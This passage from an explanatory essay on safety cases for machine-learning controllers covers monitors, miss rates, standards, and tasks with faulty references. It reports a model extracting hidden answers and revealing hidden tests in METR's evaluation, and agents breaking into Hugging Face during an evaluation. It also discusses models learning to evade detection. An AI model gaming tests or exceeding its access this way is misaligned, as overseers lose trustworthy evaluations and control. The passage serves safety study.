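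Testing the whole system directly for a rate of 10⁻⁹ also takes 3 billion demands, so treating the controller and the monitor separately does not shorten the test. The separate approach requires 3/m failures, each of which takes 1/p demands to collect. The total is 3/(p × m) demands, and p × m is the target rate. An imperfect fallback adds to the work, because its failure rate after a warning would also have to be below one in a million.

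The requirement is much easier to meet for the travel agent. If it gets one booking in 100 wrong and its users accept one in 1,000, the monitor can miss up to 10% of the errors. To show that it stays within this limit, the company needs about 30 wrong bookings, all caught by the monitor, and could expect to find that many among 3,000 trips.

Engineers can also keep recordings of past failures and run each new monitor on them. With 3,000 recorded failures, they could show that a monitor misses fewer than one failure in 1,000 without waiting for new failures to happen. The recordings lose their value when the controller changes. If engineers use them to choose between monitors, they need a fresh set for the final measurement.

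Interpretability could in principle reduce the burden further. If engineers could prove that every dangerous command from a landing network depends on one internal signal, they could verify a simple check on that signal instead of waiting for failures. Such a proof would serve the purpose of a design review, but researchers have so far managed this only for very small networks.

### Patterns for safety cases

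Safety engineers reuse arguments in the form of patterns, which are templates of claims and supporting evidence with gaps for the details of a particular system. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, provide one for explanations. Its main claim is that a model is sufficiently interpretable for its intended use. To support it, engineers must show that:

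- the method explains the right thing and is faithful enough to the model,
- the explanation reaches the right people at the right time and place, and
- those people can understand its format.

Ward and Habli apply the pattern to a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease. One network turns a scan of the retina into a map of its tissues, and another derives a diagnosis from the map. Doctors can look at the map, which resembles a step in their own work. The map is a faithful account of how the two networks work together because the second network uses it, but it doesn't explain either network's internal computation.

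The pattern requires a developer who cites a heat map to say who will use it and why anyone should believe it. But a model can be interpretable without being safe, so the wider safety case must still show that the explanation reduces failures. If 60% of wrong diagnoses come from a wrong map and doctors notice 80% of the wrong maps, they would catch 48% of the wrong diagnoses, and m would be 52%. A developer would have to measure both percentages, and could not assume that errors in the second network would be as easy to see as wrong maps.

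Projects also differ in what they need from an explanation. Ward's *Interpretability requirements* contrasts projects that need to explain accidents afterwards with projects where an accident is unacceptable and developers therefore need to predict the model's behaviour in advance.

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, covers the whole development of a learned component. Engineers start from the safety requirements that the wider system places on the component, then build linked arguments about the data, training, verification and deployment. At deployment, they must show that the system stays acceptably safe when the component makes the errors they expect. Monitors and fallbacks belong in that part of the argument, where engineers can use the residual-failure formula to quantify the failures that remain.

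A car that takes instructions in words poses a further problem, because a passenger may tell it to do something dangerous. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built a safety case for SimLingo, a driving system of this kind that runs in a simulator. They analysed nine situations, such as crossing an intersection, overtaking and reversing, and wrote one pattern for rejecting dangerous instructions and another for accepting safe ones. A system that rejected every instruction would satisfy only the first pattern.

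The patterns organise the evidence but do not determine how much is enough. To show that SimLingo accepts fewer than one dangerous instruction in 1,000 in each of the nine situations, engineers would need about 27,000 tests without a mistake. According to the safety case, SimLingo uses a camera as its sensor, so a monitor that relied on the same camera would have the same blind spots.

### Safety cases for frontier models

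In 2024, Anthropic published sketches of three components that might appear in a safety case for a future model capable of serious sabotage. One was an argument from interpretability, in which researchers would examine the model's internal computation and try to rule out deceptive reasoning. Anthropic presented the sketches as hypothetical and listed assumptions they depended on.

Lee and colleagues list seven families of evidence for AI safety cases, including such mechanistic evidence, tests, expert judgement, formal methods and field data. They do not expect mechanistic evidence to support the argument on its own, because they think the mechanisms of large networks cannot yet be interpreted in causal terms.

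Safety engineers criticised AI developers' early frameworks for relying on weaker evidence. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) found that none of the company or government frameworks they examined mentioned guards, diversity or defence in depth. The frameworks relied instead on measures such as red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, and further training of the same model.

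OpenAI has since built several layers of protection around its models. In July 2026, its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the monitoring that OpenAI expanded afterwards. Classifiers read the model's activations at every token it produces and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If an alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

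Each stage can miss real violations. If the classifiers flag 95% of violations and the investigators report 90% of those, staff learn of 85.5% of violations. Staff also take time to respond. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 actions in an hour, so the sandbox has to contain the damage until somebody responds.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

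*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, gives further details of the guidelines. Monitoring must catch a high share of known kinds of misbehaviour, and training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. A colleague who did not help write the safety case looks for flaws in it, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissenting report. Any senior reviewer can then veto the run.

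The automatic stop removes one way for the fallback to fail, because an employee can no longer let a run continue by ignoring an alert. The dissenting report could expose blind spots that the training team shares. But a high detection rate for known kinds of misbehaviour does not bound the miss rate for unknown kinds, and the guidelines as reported set no maximum rate of missed failures.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that the company's processes now include safety cases. OpenAI also evaluates "monitorability", which is how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, during training and before deployment. This comes close to measuring m. The company also has teams of its strongest models try to escape the sandboxes, which tests the containment separately from the monitors. Separate tests do not show how often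 both would fail together, and a model that can defeat one may also be better able to defeat the other.

### Aviation and road standards

Regulators and standards bodies increasingly expect developers to monitor learned components. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out objectives in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. Under these objectives, developers should monitor whether inputs stay within the conditions they designed the system for and whether outputs stay within performance limits. The explanations that users receive should also indicate how reliable the output is, based on measurements or an estimate of uncertainty. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on NPA 2025-07, its first regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation, which builds on this guidance.

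SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have worked together on ARP6983/ED-324, a process for developing and certifying aircraft and ground systems that contain machine learning. It was still a draft in mid-2025. An alternative is to guard an untrusted component, and aviation already has a standard for this. Bloomfield and Rushby cite F3269-17, which endorses conventional runtime guards for unmanned aircraft.

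In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles as a publicly available specification rather than a full international standard. It covers safety requirements for AI components, the argument that they meet those requirements, and safety measures during operation. UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires a safety case but leaves the choice of technology to the developer. A company can therefore use confidence estimates or explanations if it can justify its claims about them.

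UL 4600 also has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the claims in a safety case still hold. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a car should stay at least one metre from pedestrians. If one car often comes closer, its sensors may be dirty, but if the whole fleet does, the design or the safety case may be wrong.

Warnings make good indicators because they are much more frequent than accidents. Suppose a safety case assumes a warning on 1% of demands. Engineers would then expect about 100 warnings in 10,000 demands, and 300 would be clear evidence that conditions had changed or that the monitor was faulty. They can check the assumed miss rate in the same way if they find out later which outputs were wrong. If a controller fails once in 1,000 demands and its monitor misses 10% of those failures, there should be about 10 missed failures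 in 100,000 demands. If engineers find 30, the assumption is almost certainly wrong. In a busy fleet, they can detect a miss rate of 30% within weeks, but they would need billions of demands to confirm a miss rate of one in a million.

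## Tasks whose correct output the designers cannot state

To measure how many failures a monitor misses, engineers have to find out which outputs were wrong. They can usually do this for a flight booking or a steering command. It is much harder when a controller's solution is too complicated for anyone to judge. One argument holds that neither confidence estimates nor explanations can make up for this. It has four premises:

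1. A confidence estimate predicts agreement with a reference. The reference is whatever engineers used to decide which outputs counted as right, such as labels, a reward or recorded failures.
2. On complicated tasks, the designers' reference is wrong or missing for some outputs.
3. An output that satisfies the reference but not the designers' intent can therefore receive high confidence, even from a perfectly calibrated estimate.
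4. An explanation of such an output exposes the problem only to someone who can recognise sound reasoning on that task.

The reference in the robot studies was mildly faulty, because a run could count as a success even if the robot knocked over a glass.

Suppose a controller produces 10,000 outputs, and someone who knew the designers' intent perfectly could sort them:

| | Meets the intent | Does not meet the intent |
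|---|---|---|
| Satisfies the reference | 9,700 | 200 |
| Fails the reference | 20 | 80 |

A confidence estimate that predicted the reference perfectly would trigger 100 warnings. It would catch 80 bad outputs and miss 200, a miss rate of 71%. But engineers who scored it against the reference would measure a miss rate of zero. More data or better calibration would not help, because the estimate already predicts the reference perfectly.

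The reference in this example is wrong on only 2.2% of outputs but, as with coverage, the errors could all fall in one dangerous group, such as outputs during storms.

Training can also make strategies that exploit a flaw in the reference common in practice, even when few possible strategies do so. Suppose one strategy in 10,000 exploits a flaw and so scores higher than any sound strategy. An engineer who picked a strategy at random would almost never get one of these. A training procedure that tried 50,000 random strategies and kept the best would have a 99.3% chance of keeping one.

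If the premises hold, a low measured miss rate does not bound the number of bad outputs that satisfy the reference. Warnings are still useful, since they catch 80 bad outputs in the example, and high confidence is not a bad sign, since 98% of the outputs without a warning are fine. The first premise does not apply to some tools. A novelty detector responds to unfamiliar inputs whether or not the reference is right, mechanistic anomaly detection looks for an unusual cause behind an output, and a Bayesian harm estimate can treat each reading of an unclear goal as a separate hypothesis.

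### A strategy that no engineer can evaluate

A hypothetical controller for a national electricity grid adjusts power stations, charges and discharges batteries, and switches lines on and off. Its designers train it in a simulator to keep a stability score high. The score measures how steady the voltage and frequency stay at 500 places on the grid over an hour. The controller finds a strategy that makes thousands of small adjustments a minute and scores 99 out of 100. The engineers' own best strategy scores 95, and they cannot work out why the controller's does better.

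The new strategy may really make the grid more stable. Or it may keep the 500 points steady by using up reserves that the grid would need if a large power station failed. The score does not include those reserves, so it would be 99 either way. Most of the tools would also give much the same result in both cases:

| Tool | Likely result, whether or not the strategy is sound |
|---|---|
| Error bar on the predicted score | A narrow range around 99 |
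| Calibrated confidence that the score will exceed 95 | About 99%, and right about 99% of the time |
| Ensemble that predicts the score | Close agreement |
| Novelty detector | Warnings at first, which stop once engineers add the new grid states to the training data |
| Attribution | Battery levels and line flows had the most effect |
| Stated reasons | The adjustments keep voltage and frequency steady |

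None of these results is false. The stated reasons could even be faithful, because the controller may have chosen its adjustments for exactly that effect.

Mechanistic interpretability might do better. Researchers might find an internal signal that tracks the charge left in the batteries, and see that the controller drains them whenever this raises the score. Any grid engineer would recognise this danger because it is familiar. If the danger instead came from an interaction among thousands of devices that nobody had studied, engineers might not recognise it even from an equally accurate account of the computation. Anomaly detection would need trusted outputs for comparison, and there are none if the controller has always used the same strategy.

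The premise about explanations is the easiest of the four to dispute, because people can learn. Engineers who cannot evaluate the strategy today might be able to after studying it for a year, and a good explanation would help them learn faster. Their inability would then be temporary, and how much it matters would depend on whether the operators keep the controller out of service until the engineers can evaluate its strategy.

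### Faulty references in practice

Programming benchmarks give some idea of how often a reference is wrong, because engineers can re-examine the tests. SWE-bench Verified, which Barkan and colleagues used to study overconfidence, contains 500 tasks. In each task, a model reads a description of a fault in an existing program and changes the code. The change counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. Three experts independently reviewed each task before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024.

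OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out, and the remaining seven had other faults.

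These 82 tasks are 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass them without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Some models did have inside knowledge. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled when the software's developers had added a parameter that the tests required. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

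OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken too. This affects the results of Kaddour and colleagues, who used 100 of those tasks to show that agents overestimate their success. In the extreme case, where the tests wrongly rejected 30 good solutions from each agent, the true success rate of GPT-5.2 Codex would be 65% instead of 35%, still below its average prediction of 73%. For Claude Opus 4.5, it would be 57%, close to its prediction of 61%. The real effect is probably smaller, but some of the apparent overconfidence may come from faulty tests.

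Most of these faults cause tests to reject good outputs, so a confidence estimate trained on their results would raise false alarms. The argument about undetected failures depends on the opposite fault, where tests accept bad outputs.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found many such passes when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR was measuring the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in working time for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. It counts as cheating any attempt that exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The estimated time horizon depends on how METR scores these attempts:

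| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row, but the highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. METR considers none of the estimates robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

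METR did not report the model's confidence, but an agent that has copied the expected answer has good reason to expect to pass the test. If calibration were measured against raw test results, high confidence in these attempts would count as well calibrated.

METR recognised this cheating, so it could correct the reference. Undetected cheating would be worse. METR finds it reassuring that the model's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI detected and reported it. If future models showed much less misbehaviour, METR might become more concerned, because those models could have learned to evade detection. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also warns that models now exploit loopholes in evaluations more often, so tests before release could miss dangerous capabilities.

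### Checking without understanding

People can sometimes check a solution they could not have found and cannot follow. Johann Schumann, the NASA engineer, gave Muehlhauser the example of a program that finds the prime factors of large numbers. Such a program is complicated and hard to verify, but anyone can check an answer by multiplying the factors, for example by confirming that 83 × 97 is 8,051. Engineers can verify a small checker once and then run it on every answer.

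Schumann and his colleagues applied this idea to software that writes aerospace programs. The generator produces detailed annotations along with each program. A second tool turns these into a list of statements that can be proved only if the program is safe. A theorem prover searches for proofs of these statements, and a small checker confirms them. The generator and the prover are far too large to verify, but engineers do not have to trust either, because the checker would reject a faulty proof.

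When a checker can determine whether an output is acceptable, the controller's confidence hardly matters, because the output is accepted or rejected on the result of the check alone. Explanations of the output also matter less, since nobody has to judge the controller's reasoning.

OpenAI's recent work in mathematics is an extreme example of a task whose correct output the designers cannot state. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave an unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and published the resulting manuscripts in October 2026. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results have proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

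A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Lean would reject a step that depended on a wrong sign. Mint does not report whether the three manuscripts had Lean proofs, so the withdrawals do not show how much more reliable the Lean-checked results are.

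Readers of the unchecked manuscripts have to judge the reasoning themselves. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable. He also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof, which make up more than half of the total.

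Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who looked up one of his favourite problems and found the paper unintelligible. The article's author also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and its answer described at least one prominent result as "a serious hallucination". This is another confidence judgement that an expert needs to check.

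### What a checker leaves to trust

Even a perfect checker confirms only the formal statement it is given. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a faulty proof of the true theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate this proof into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result even though the written proof is wrong.

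Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. OpenAI had announced the proof in September 2026, before releasing the 722 manuscripts. One estimate in the written proof requires information about four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean estimates require five. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does prove a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

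Such mismatches matter to anyone using the paper to understand why the theorem is true, because the Lean check does not show that the paper's explanation is sound. Someone who only needs the theorem can ignore them.

The formal statement can also be wrong. Schumann said the practical bottleneck in NASA's system is that "you have to trust your safety policy and the domain theory". The safety policy defines what counts as safe, and the domain theory contains the facts about the world that the proofs rely on. In his experience, a formula longer than five lines very likely contains a bug, and he knew of no easy way around this.

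Even in the factoring example, the check can be wrong. A checker that only multiplies the factors would accept 5 × 6 as the prime factorization of 30, so the engineers must also require every factor to be prime.

Many tasks also have no quick way to check whether an output is correct. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the correctness of proofs for one set of research problems is hard to establish without expert review. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies modern particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that the company withheld the proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it, and that the committee wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. This kind of review is too slow for a controller that has to act within seconds.

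### Defining harm instead of the best action

A safety case has to show that a controller avoids harm, and harm is often much easier to define than the best action. Designers who don't know the best way to run a power grid can still require that no line overheats and that the grid survives the loss of any single power station or line. Grid operators already plan for the second requirement, which they call the N−1 criterion.

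Engineers could apply it to the new strategy by simulating the loss of each component in turn. With 1,000 components and one second per simulation, this takes about 17 minutes. A strategy that had used up the reserves would fail when the simulation removed a large power station. The test can therefore distinguish two cases that most of the monitoring tools cannot, and engineers do not have to understand the strategy to use it.

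Tacchella's proofs that a network's output stays within safe bounds work in a similar way. In his MIRI interview, he doubts that verification before use will be enough for highly autonomous robots, because most of the situations they will meet are hard to describe beforehand. He suggests efficient monitors that check certain safety conditions while the robot runs. He also proposes building robots with soft bodies, which make some movements safe whatever the software does.

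This is probably the strongest reply to the argument, but it moves the difficulty to defining harm. Schumann assumes that, for software of reasonable complexity, the specification contains at least as many bugs as the code. The N−1 criterion, for instance, does not cover two failures at once. A system with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs, and testing them all would take almost six days on one computer. More computers would solve that problem, but somebody first has to realise that pairs need testing.

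The simulator is part of the domain theory. If it leaves out a slow oscillation between distant regions, a strategy that causes one will pass every test. The risk is greater if the engineers also trained the controller in that simulator, because training may have favoured strategies that exploit the omission. Testing in a second simulator, built by a different team from different data, would help, although the two teams could make the same mistake.

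Harm can also arise outside the system that engineers specified. Schumann's example is TCAS, the collision avoidance system that came before ACAS Xu. Researchers had written and analysed formal specifications of it, but in 2002 two aircraft collided near Überlingen, Germany, after pilots received conflicting instructions from TCAS and an air traffic controller. To rule out such accidents, a specification would have to cover how people respond, and Schumann considered it a big unsolved problem to model human behaviour accurately in systems that combine people and machines.

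Engineers can compensate for an incomplete definition of unsafe behavior by making it broad. For example, they could forbid the grid controller from letting reserves fall below a generous minimum or changing more than a few settings at once. This protects against some dangers that nobody has identified, but it may also rule out the strategy that made the controller worth having.

### Dividing a judgement into parts

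No single engineer understands every part of an airliner, but its safety case divides the main claim into smaller ones that specialists can check. A Lean proof similarly divides a theorem into steps small enough for a computer to check. People might be able to judge a strategy too complicated for any one of them in the same way.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested a related method in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two language models argued for different answers to a question about a story that the judges could not read. The models could quote from the story, and software marked the genuine quotations, so the judges could base their decision on a few short passages. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

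The result shows that people can judge answers they could not have worked out themselves. But the judges were wrong in 12% of cases, and the researchers could measure this only because other people had read the story and knew the answers. Nobody has an answer key for the grid strategy. A short quotation is also easier to assess than a claim about how thousands of devices interact.

Dividing a judgement into parts introduces new errors. Suppose engineers divide the grid strategy into 100 parts, and the reviewer of each part wrongly rejects a sound one 1% of the time. If these mistakes are independent, 63% of sound strategies will fail at least one review. Requiring a second reviewer to confirm every rejection would cut this to about 1%, but a second reviewer who missed a real flaw could then overrule a first who had caught it.

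A strategy may also be flawed even when each of its parts is sound. A reviewer would be right to approve letting one battery run low, because that is harmless, but it is dangerous for a thousand to run low at the same time. Somebody therefore has to establish that the strategy is safe if all of its parts pass review, and a mistake in that claim has the same effect as a mistake in Schumann's safety policy.

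### Where warnings on single outputs are enough

The contribution of a faulty reference can be added to the earlier estimate of missed failures. Let p be the share of outputs that fail the reference, m the share of those that the monitor misses, and r the share of all outputs that satisfy the reference but are bad. If none of the last group triggers a warning, the share of bad outputs without a warning is at most

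p × m + r.

Suppose a travel agent fails the reference on 1% of bookings, its monitor misses 10% of these failures, and another 0.5% of bookings meet the reference but are not what the traveller wanted. Up to 0.6% of bookings are then bad but not flagged. A perfect monitor would lower this only to 0.5%, so the company would gain more by improving the reference.

The company can also measure r by asking travellers about a random sample of bookings that satisfied the reference. If 3,000 travellers in a row were happy with their bookings, that would show that r is below about 0.1%. This works because travellers can recognise a bad booking. Engineers cannot audit a sample of the grid strategy's outputs this way, because nobody can recognise a bad output by examining it.

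Tasks therefore differ in whether somebody can check the output, whether engineers can specify the harm, and whether there is time to check:

| Task | Can the output be checked? | Can harm be specified? | Is there time to check? | Use of warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booking a flight | Yes, by the traveller | Mostly | Yes | Enough if mistakes are cheap |
| Proving a theorem stated in Lean | Yes, by software | Yes, as a failed proof | Yes | Hardly needed |
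| Proving a theorem on paper | By a few experts | Yes, as an invalid step | Usually | Help experts choose what to check first |
| Repairing a program | Partly, by tests and reviewers | Partly | Usually | Direct reviewers to doubtful changes |
| Advising a pilot to turn | Yes, in simulation | Yes | Not in flight | Add to proofs and a guard |
| Running a grid with an opaque strategy | No | Partly | Before use, but not during a failure | Not enough |

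The safety argument in the first row can rest mainly on warnings because the traveller provides a good reference for the correct output, mistakes do limited damage, and there is a usable fallback. The same agent would need more protection if it could spend a company's whole travel budget in a minute, but that harm would be easy to specify and a conventional spending limit would prevent it.

Engineers can check turn advisories in advance, with proofs and simulations, because they know what separation between two aircraft is safe. A confidence estimate may catch some of the remaining errors, but a person has no time to investigate each warning.

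Designers can sometimes change a task to make it easier to check. The controller could propose a plan an hour ahead, and the grid operator could test it in simulation against the loss of each component and use it only if it passes. Conventional equipment could hold a fixed reserve that the controller cannot use. The engineers would still not understand the strategy, and the protection would still depend on the simulator and on their definition of harm. But they can examine both before the controller runs the grid, and a mistake in the strategy would cause a blackout only if the test missed it and it exhausted the reserve.
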